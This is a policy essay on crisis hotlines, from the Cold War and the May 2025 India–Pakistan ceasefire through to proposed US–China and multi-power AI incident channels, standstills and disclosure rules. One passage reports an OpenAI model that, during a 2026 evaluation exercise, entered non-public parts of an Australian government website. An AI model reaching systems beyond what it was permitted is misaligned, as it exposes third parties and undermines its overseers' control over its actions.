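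Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the operators in Washington and Moscow contact each other every two hours to test the line. They admit that the centers' contribution to preventing war is hard to measure, but argue that the centers have proved their worth. Rose Gottemoeller negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, so she was judging a system her own work relied on.

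When relations with the United States broke down over the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending most of the notifications the treaty required. But it kept to a separate agreement on announcing missile launches. On 21 November 2024, it notified the Americans through the centers about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officers who saw the launch on their sensors therefore had a reason to think it was not the start of a nuclear attack.

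Germany had nothing like this in 1914. A notification can still mislead, as the Russian generals' assurances did. But inspectors and satellites could check many of the notifications sent under the arms treaties, which made lying riskier.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on several crisis channels, but none of the agreements obliges Chinese officials to answer a call. In 1998 the two countries agreed to set up a direct link between their presidents, and their defence ministries signed an agreement on regular talks about safety at sea. They added a telephone link between the defence ministries in 2008.

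On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. For about twelve hours Chinese officials did not take calls from the American ambassador. China released the crew after eleven days, after the ambassador delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

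On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China's defence ministry refused. It later said the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House of Representatives.

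The two cases may have different explanations. In 2001 the officials the ambassador was calling probably had no authority to speak until the party leadership had decided what to say. In 2023 the refusal itself expressed displeasure. Chinese officers have also objected to crisis lines in principle, arguing that the lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. Better equipment would not solve any of these problems.

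In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military channels, but progress was slow the following spring, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart in April 2024 (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In November 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, said he and the Chinese defence minister had agreed to set up channels for defusing problems.

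Working-level contacts were active again by late 2026. American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication. They considered additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the American statement in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which suggests that the Americans consider the existing channels insufficient. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman confirmed the meeting, the fourth of its kind, and said the two defence establishments were coordinating dialogues at different levels. Naval officers then met in Shanghai on 18–20 November. They reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global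 Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

Contact between field commanders has also resumed. The commander of China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, met the head of American forces in the Pacific in Canada, their first meeting, according to *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary from September. These two officers would probably hear of a collision near Taiwan before their ministers did.

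The state of the leader-level line is less clear. Xi and President Donald Trump spoke by telephone several times in 2025, so their staffs can arrange a call. But a call prepared over days is weak evidence that Xi would answer one within an hour of a collision. Neither government's statement on the November talks mentions the presidential link or promises a reply in an emergency.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

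A telephone line connects the directors general of military operations of the Indian and Pakistani armies. Officers have used it since the 1970s, mostly for routine calls about incidents on the disputed border in Kashmir. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026), a study based on thirty interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, reports that the line went unused in some earlier crises because each side feared the other would use it to deceive.

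On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and four days of air, drone and missile attacks followed. Early on 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that plans the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

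That afternoon the two directors general agreed by telephone to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air. The call began at 3.35 p.m. Indian time, according to India's foreign secretary, quoted in Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025). The Indian foreign ministry later said that Pakistan had trouble connecting for technical reasons, so its embassy in Delhi passed on the request for a call at 12.37 p.m., and the two sides then fixed a time when the Indian general was free. Even with a dedicated line, the call took about three hours to arrange, while both air forces were ready to strike again.

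The delay may have been partly deliberate. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff at the time, said in August 2026 that India had kept Pakistan waiting because it wanted to achieve its military aims first and had planned more strikes (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026). He has reasons to present the ceasefire as a favour from the stronger side. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* criticises him for leaving out India's loss of aircraft and for dismissing foreign mediation.

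The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the Indian prime minister on 9 May to warn of a high risk of escalation. It concludes that the United States played a major part, especially in the last hours. India insists that the two armies settled the matter themselves. Both accounts can be true, since American officials seem to have offered good offices, or perhaps some mediation, while the generals worked out when and how the firing would stop.

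Sources also disagree about how much the two armies used the line before 10 May. McClafferty's interviewees said that both sides kept using it throughout the crisis, but The Independent reported that the two commanders spoke on 10 May for the first time since the fighting began. Perhaps their staffs exchanged messages while the commanders did not talk.

The ceasefire broke down within hours but then held (Grare, *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, 2025). The Indian general sent his Pakistani counterpart a hotline message about the violations, and the two had already arranged to speak again on 12 May (The Week, *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding*, 2025). This follow-up may have been the hotline's most useful contribution. After a ceasefire, some units usually keep firing because they have not received the order or do not want to obey it, so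 commanders need a quick way to find out whether the other side has abandoned the ceasefire.

### The channels compared

| Channel | What it carries | Who answers | What obliges a reply | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Written messages between leaders | Operators, who pass messages to the leader | Nothing. Each side must only deliver messages promptly | Clarified American flights in 1967. Leaders bypassed it for the worst exchange of 1973 |
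| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Warnings and complaints about ships and aircraft | Naval attachés and staffs | The agreement, with a yearly review | Incidents fell by 60 per cent in two years, during a thaw |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Notices of launches, exercises and weapons | Duty officers | Treaties oblige each side to send notices | Heavy use. Launch notices survived the break over Ukraine |
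| US–China military lines | Ministers' and commanders' calls, talks on encounters | Whoever the Chinese leadership authorises | Nothing | Unanswered in 2001 and 2023. Regular talks in 2026 |
| India–Pakistan military line | Border incidents, ceasefire terms | Directors general of military operations | Nothing beyond custom | Settled the ceasefire of May 2025 after leaders had decided to stop |

### Do calls work only when both sides want restraint?

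Sceptics say that crisis channels work only when they are hardly needed, because a hotline reflects goodwill rather than causing peace. In 1967 neither superpower wanted to fight the other over Israel. In 2025 the generals could agree on a ceasefire because their governments had already decided on one, and McClafferty's interviewees told her that the line depends on this. When China did not want to talk, it did not answer. The emperors of 1914 also had a fast and direct connection, and it did not prevent the war.

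Founders Pledge's *Call Me Maybe*, a short review for donors, finds a clear rationale for hotlines but little empirical evidence that they work. Researchers have few serious crises to study, and governments keep many of the messages secret. Governments that set up hotlines may already want to avoid war, so comparing pairs of states with and without a hotline could exaggerate its effect.

Two governments that want restraint can still fail to achieve it, and a crisis channel is most useful in such cases. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out in October 1962, and slow messages made it harder to find one. In 1914 Wilhelm never learned that Nicholas had withdrawn his first order for general mobilisation. It is therefore not much of an objection that a channel needs some willingness on both sides, though the sceptics are probably right that it cannot create a wish for peace. Berchtold could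 have refused the halt proposal just as easily by telephone.

Leaders do not always know what they want before a message arrives. Wilhelm's telegram changed Nicholas's mind for less than a day, but that time would have been valuable if somebody had used it to negotiate a standstill.

The sceptical argument also applies less well to routine channels. Russia sent its launch notice in 2024 while it was on very bad terms with the United States and trying to intimidate Ukraine's supporters. Russia needed only a narrow interest in not being mistaken for a nuclear attacker, and an office already set up to send the message. Naval rules work similarly, since a captain can follow them without believing the other government is friendly.

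Some of the sceptics' best examples are also ambiguous. China did not answer American calls in the crises of 2001 and 2023, and both ended without fighting, so the calls were evidently not essential. But in both cases the dangerous event was already over when the Americans rang. An unanswered call would matter much more if a collision was still drawing in other ships and aircraft, and each commander had only minutes to decide whether the other side had meant to attack.

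The Chinese objection that a safety line encourages risk-taking is harder to dismiss. In May 2025 India and Pakistan both thought they could control escalation, and McClafferty finds that this confidence led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. She attributes the confidence mainly to nuclear deterrence, and nobody has shown that the telephone line contributed. But leaders who expect to be able to stop a fight with one call may be more willing to start it. On 10 May that call took three hours to arrange.

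## Crisis channels for several AI powers

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a crisis channel specifically for AI. They are the only two clear AI powers today, meaning states that have, or control firms that have, the most capable AI systems. Their officials now have to decide what counts as urgent, who answers, and what each side stops doing while they talk. Grey and Bethmann Hollweg had to improvise such choices in a week.

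### American and Chinese talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on it, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not create a procedure for either side to ask how the other was applying this principle.

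Under Trump, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a leading part in the talks. In May 2026 he said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the talks depend partly on an American lead that may not last. In September the two countries' economic and trade teams discussed AI shortly before Xi visited Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The Americans wanted a "notification mechanism" for serious AI incidents, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026).

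The two governments described the agreement from the visit differently. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a bilateral channel for "AI incidents". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, but the Chinese ministry did not use it.

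The names could matter in a crisis. If an ordinary military drone strayed over a border because of a software fault, Chinese officials might expect a message about an AI incident while American officials saw nothing involving super intelligence. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap after the May summit, when both governments claimed to want stability but meant different things by it.

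The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. A Beijing think-tank official quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

The governments seem to want different things from the talks. In October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called for joint work on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent, whose aims were narrower, expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September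 that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. An automated air-defence system firing at one drone would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second.

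Two days before that meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Which existing bodies could carry an urgent message?

Other countries have also set up AI bodies, mostly for research and discussion. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union but not China, launched a network of government institutes that test AI models. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

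| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Could it carry an urgent message? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Yes, once both governments staff it |
| AI Dialogue, September 2026 | United States, China | No. Officials meet occasionally |
| Statements on human control, 2024 and 2026 | United States, China | No. They are principles |
| Military telephone lines | United States, China | Yes, if the other side answers |
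| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | United States, Russia | Yes. They have also handled cyber incidents since 2013 |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Only among members, and mainly on technical matters |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Experts; all UN members | No. They work on a yearly cycle |
| UN directory of cyber contacts, 2024 | More than 100 states | Yes, but to specialists rather than leaders |
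| UN Security Council | Fifteen states | Yes, but any of five members can veto a decision |

None of these would give three AI powers a private link where all three could read the same message at once. Three leaders can still meet, however. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for more than an hour and discussed nuclear arms and Ukraine, in their countries' first three-way talks (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026)).

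### Proposals for hotlines and notification rules

Researchers suggested AI crisis measures well before the governments agreed on a channel. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. They worried that a commander who sees an unmanned ship behave aggressively cannot tell whether somebody ordered it to. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) listed measures that governments and AI firms could adopt, including crisis hotlines and shared incident reports.

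In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for national AI safety authorities to agree on registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. A tripwire is a capability or event that triggers an agreed response, so officials do not have to argue during an emergency about whether it is serious enough to act on.

The September channel has no published tripwires. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two governments might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that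 the two governments need a habit of talking. Their institute is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to serve many countries and keep working during a conflict.

The best-known strategy paper in this field relies more on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain decisive superiority. The sabotage would begin with espionage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, might extend to bombing data centres. Because every power expects this, they argue, none can safely race for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

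"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes communication measures to keep this deterrent stable. It says governments should make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should also distinguish projects that threaten other states from ordinary uses of AI, and build large data centres away from cities. The paper raises the possibility of inspections by AI systems that would report violations without revealing trade secrets. It says much less about what governments should tell each other in the first hours after an accident.

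Critics doubt that states could see one another's projects clearly enough. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough, or attack in response to one that had not happened. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that threats of sabotage could themselves cause escalation.

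Both criticisms are persuasive. Sabotage is most useful before a rival's project succeeds, so a government that believes its rival is close to succeeding has a reason to cut the talks short. German generals felt a similar pressure once Russia began to mobilise in 1914. A crisis channel would be more useful if it were combined with measures that made waiting less dangerous.

### Who may call a meeting, and how fast

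In 1914 Jagow could block Grey's conference by insisting that only Austria-Hungary and Russia could call it. AI powers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand that any of them may call a meeting without giving reasons. Duty officers might speak within an hour, and senior officials within twelve. Attending would not commit any power to a settlement, which would at least answer Jagow's objection that the conference would amount to a court of arbitration.

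None of the proposals described above includes an automatic meeting of this kind, so the rule is an inference from 1914. Its main weakness is that a government could call meetings to harass a rival or tie up its staff. A yearly review of the meetings called, as in the naval agreement, would probably discourage this better than a high threshold, which would force officials to accuse the other side of something serious before they could ask a question.

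The channel also needs some protection from other disputes. The American and Chinese economic teams have handled much of the AI agenda, and the two governments are still negotiating over tariffs and chips. An incident line run by the same officials as the trade talks could stop working during a trade dispute, as some military talks stopped in 2022 over Taiwan. Separate duty officers who keep working whatever happens elsewhere would be safer.

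### What a standstill covers and when it lapses

Published proposals for pausing AI mostly concern long pauses. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, but did not say which outsiders. Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty with limits on training and a system for monitoring AI chips. Such a treaty would take years to negotiate and put into effect, whereas a crisis standstill would have to start within hours and might last only a few days.

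In July 1914 several of the proposed standstills left out the measures that most worried one of the parties, such as mobilisation. AI powers would need to list the activities they meant. They could separately agree to:

- make no attacks on one another's data centres, laboratories or AI firms;
- make no use of the newly discovered capability against one another;
- connect no new AI system to weapons or military command;
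- start no training run above an agreed size.

The standstill would also need a starting time, an end and a notice period. It could last 72 hours and end automatically unless everyone renews it, with twelve hours' notice required from any government that wants to leave early. Automatic expiry would make the standstill easier to accept, because no government would be promising to give up an advantage for good. The notice period would reduce the risk that one side uses the pause to prepare a surprise. These details are again an inference from the gaps in Grey's proposals.

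Verification would be harder than in 1914. Reservists and trains were difficult to hide for long, but a few people can copy a model or run a dangerous one inside an ordinary data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) discusses satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, whistleblowers and inspections of data centres. These methods can help find large computing sites but are much less likely to show what an algorithm has discovered.

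This is a serious objection to a promise to stop research, but a weaker one to a short standstill on actions. An attack on a data centre has visible effects, though the attacker may be hard to identify. Inspectors could also check a pause in the largest training runs, but only if governments had agreed on access and installed meters before the crisis began. Governments should therefore be readiest to leave out the limit on training, because a promise nobody can check might cause more suspicion than no promise at all.

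### Getting the full text to the person who decides

In July 1914 German officials omitted important points from what they showed Berchtold and Wilhelm. The Washington–Moscow hotline's rule of prompt delivery partly solved this problem, but a head of government may still see only a summary.

A safer rule would be to send the exact words in the sender's language, with a numbered translation, to two separate offices in the receiving government. The leader's office would have to confirm that the leader had read the message and not only a summary. Officials could still write summaries and give advice, but no single official could remove a condition unnoticed. This matters more now that leaders and their staffs can use AI systems to translate and summarise messages, since a fluent summary may give no sign that something is missing.

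The messages must also be short enough for a leader to read. LaRoche's call for common criteria and Chan's suggestion of limited technical exchanges point towards a standard form. The form could cover which system was involved, whether the incident was still going on, which of the recipient's systems might be affected, what the sender was doing, and when the next message would come. If investigators did not know the cause, the sender could say so and still meet the deadline.

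Linking every pair of powers takes three two-way links for three powers and ten for five, because *n* powers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair exchanges its own messages, slightly different versions will circulate, as they did when Grey, Lichnowsky and Benckendorff reported the same proposals. A shared link that shows every power the same text would avoid this. CATALINK's developers are working on the technical side, but governments would still have to decide whom to admit.

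### One authoritative voice, and firms that know first

Berchtold received conflicting advice from Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg, and a government in an AI crisis could hear from even more sources. A president might post on social media while the treasury secretary used the incident channel, a general used the military line and a company published its own explanation.

The powers could agree that only numbered messages on the incident channel express a government's position, and that each message must state whether it replaces an earlier one. A government that noticed a contradiction could ask about it and expect an answer within an hour. No rule can prevent a leader from denying the contradiction, as Wilhelm did to Nicholas, but a written question would make the evasion obvious.

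Firms complicate the use of crisis channels because they usually know about an AI incident before any government does. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Still, an American company's test had become a security problem for Australia, and at first nobody outside the company could have explained that it was a test.

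Governments therefore need the facts from firms quickly. A Chinese rule of 2021 requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Even a day is slow for a crisis channel, so each large AI firm could have a named duty officer who must answer the government within an hour and can show it the relevant logs.

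The firm could still shape the story, since the government would depend on its engineers. Firms also have commercial reasons to play down an accident, and governments have reasons to keep a useful discovery secret. Officials should therefore mark which parts of a message come from a firm and which their own specialists have checked. This recommendation is an inference from the Russian generals' assurances of July 1914, which their German listeners could not easily check.

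### Allies who forward a proposal and disown it

According to Szögyény, Jagow forwarded British proposals to Vienna only to satisfy London and wanted Berchtold to ignore them. AI powers will also sometimes have to communicate through allies. An American firm may have its data centre in another country, and a government may listen to its closest partner when it will not take a rival's call.

A government that forwards a proposal to its ally could attach a signed statement that it supports the proposal, opposes it or takes no position. The original sender would receive a copy of everything the ally received. If Jagow had been required to do this on 27 July, Grey would have learned the same day how little support he had in Berlin. A government could still privately disown the proposal to its ally, as Jagow apparently did, but it would run a greater risk of exposure because it would have signed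 a statement that contradicted its private message.

A rule requiring the ally to say what it would do after a refusal would help even more. Bethmann Hollweg recommended the halt without saying what Germany would do if Vienna refused. Both rules are inferences from the exchanges between Berlin and Vienna, because the proposals for AI channels described above deal mainly with rivals.

### Who can mediate when every power is a party?

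In 1914, Britain, France, Germany and Italy could at least call themselves the less interested powers, although three of them had alliances with the disputants. A state might have no stake in a collision between two drones, but every major power would have a stake in a dispute over an AI that can break the encryption its banks and ministries rely on.

The United Nations secretary-general could offer good offices and bring the dispute to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto a decision. A smaller state could host the talks. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it belongs to the network of AI institutes and in 2025 brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. But a small state could do little to check a great power's claims about an AI model or to enforce a settlement.

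Kydd's reasoning about mediators suggests dividing the work. A small state or UN official could call the meeting and keep the authoritative text. Specialists whom all the powers had accepted in advance could check technical claims. Unwelcome warnings would come from each government's own partners, who would have less reason to exaggerate the danger. This arrangement is an inference from Kydd's theory and Grey's four-power plan. Germany's behaviour shows that it could fail if the partner with the most influence does not want to use that influence.

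### A weakness in shared cryptography

On 5 December 2026 two American AI firms published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Unreleased models that each firm was testing had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

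Other governments could already have noticed signs of the discovery. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to the news site The Record. It is not publicly known whether Washington told Beijing through the September channel.

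A harder hypothetical case involves three nuclear-armed AI powers, A, B and C. A firm in A finds a way to forge a widely used type of digital signature, which computers rely on to check that a message or software update is genuine. The firm tells A's government, which orders the operators of its sensitive networks to change their systems at once. B's intelligence service sees the order and works out why. B and C both use the same signatures in parts of their military networks.

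| Hours after B learns | Without agreed rules | With the rules above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B asks its own agencies. A's embassy knows nothing | B sends a question to A and C. A acknowledges it |
| 4 | The firm's chief executive gives an interview. A's government is silent | A tells B and C, in the same words, that the weakness exists and whether it affects military networks |
| 12 | B moves its military traffic to backup lines. C notices and raises its alert | Senior officials meet and begin a 72-hour standstill |
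| 24 | A sees B and C acting together and suspects a joint attack | Specialists test A's claim while B and C replace their most important signatures |
| 84 | Each government is responding to the others' precautions | The standstill ends unless all three renew it |

A can prove part of its story without revealing the method. B's specialists create a new key and ask A to forge a signature for it. If A succeeds, B knows the weakness is real and A has named the right algorithm. But A has no comparable way to prove that it has never used the weakness against B.

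The best remedy is therefore to help B replace the vulnerable signatures. Once B has done so, A can no longer forge new orders, whatever it intended. In Fearon's model, this reduces the advantage of striking first and so eases the commitment problem. This remedy would work less well if the weakness let A decrypt messages, because B could not protect those A had already recorded.

C's involvement makes disclosure more dangerous, because once A names the algorithm, C's researchers know where to look, and their AI might find the flaw before banks and hospitals have replaced the algorithm. A could reasonably give its warning in two stages, first telling B and C which military systems to move to backup methods, then naming the algorithm only when replacements were ready. B would then have to trust A for longer. The powers would do better to agree on this order beforehand, since under pressure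 B and C would suspect that the delay suited A.

### Can a channel be used for deception?

A government exploiting the weakness would have every reason to send a calming message. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is exploiting it. If B waits, it loses 100 units if its fear is justified and nothing if it isn't, so its expected loss is 40. If B attacks A's data centre, it loses 30 in either case. B therefore attacks.

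If an honest A and a deceitful A would both say that nothing is wrong, B learns nothing from the message. The chance of deception is still 40 per cent, and B still attacks. Now suppose an acceptable message must contain enough information for B to protect itself. An honest A sends such a message nine times out of ten, but a deceitful A does so only one time in four, because the message would destroy its advantage.

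The chance that A is deceitful and sends the message is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the chance that A is honest and sends it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. When the message arrives, the chance of deception falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.64, or about 16 per cent. Waiting now has an expected loss of 16, which is less than 30, so B waits.

The numbers are invented, but they support the practical rule that governments should judge messages by what the sender gives up in sending them and ignore bare assurances. Sukhomlinov gave up very little by pledging his word of honour, whereas an invitation to inspect the railway stations would have been harder for a deceitful government to offer.

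By the same arithmetic, if A sends nothing, the chance of deception rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.36, or about 83 per cent, which is much higher than if B had never expected a message. The channel may therefore make an honest government look guilty when it is slow or still waiting for its firm's engineers. This is the best reason to insist on an immediate acknowledgement, even one that says only that officials are investigating, and to test the line every day with ordinary traffic. A and B could use the line to report minor incidents like the one on the Australian website, so that both learn how long an honest answer usually takes.
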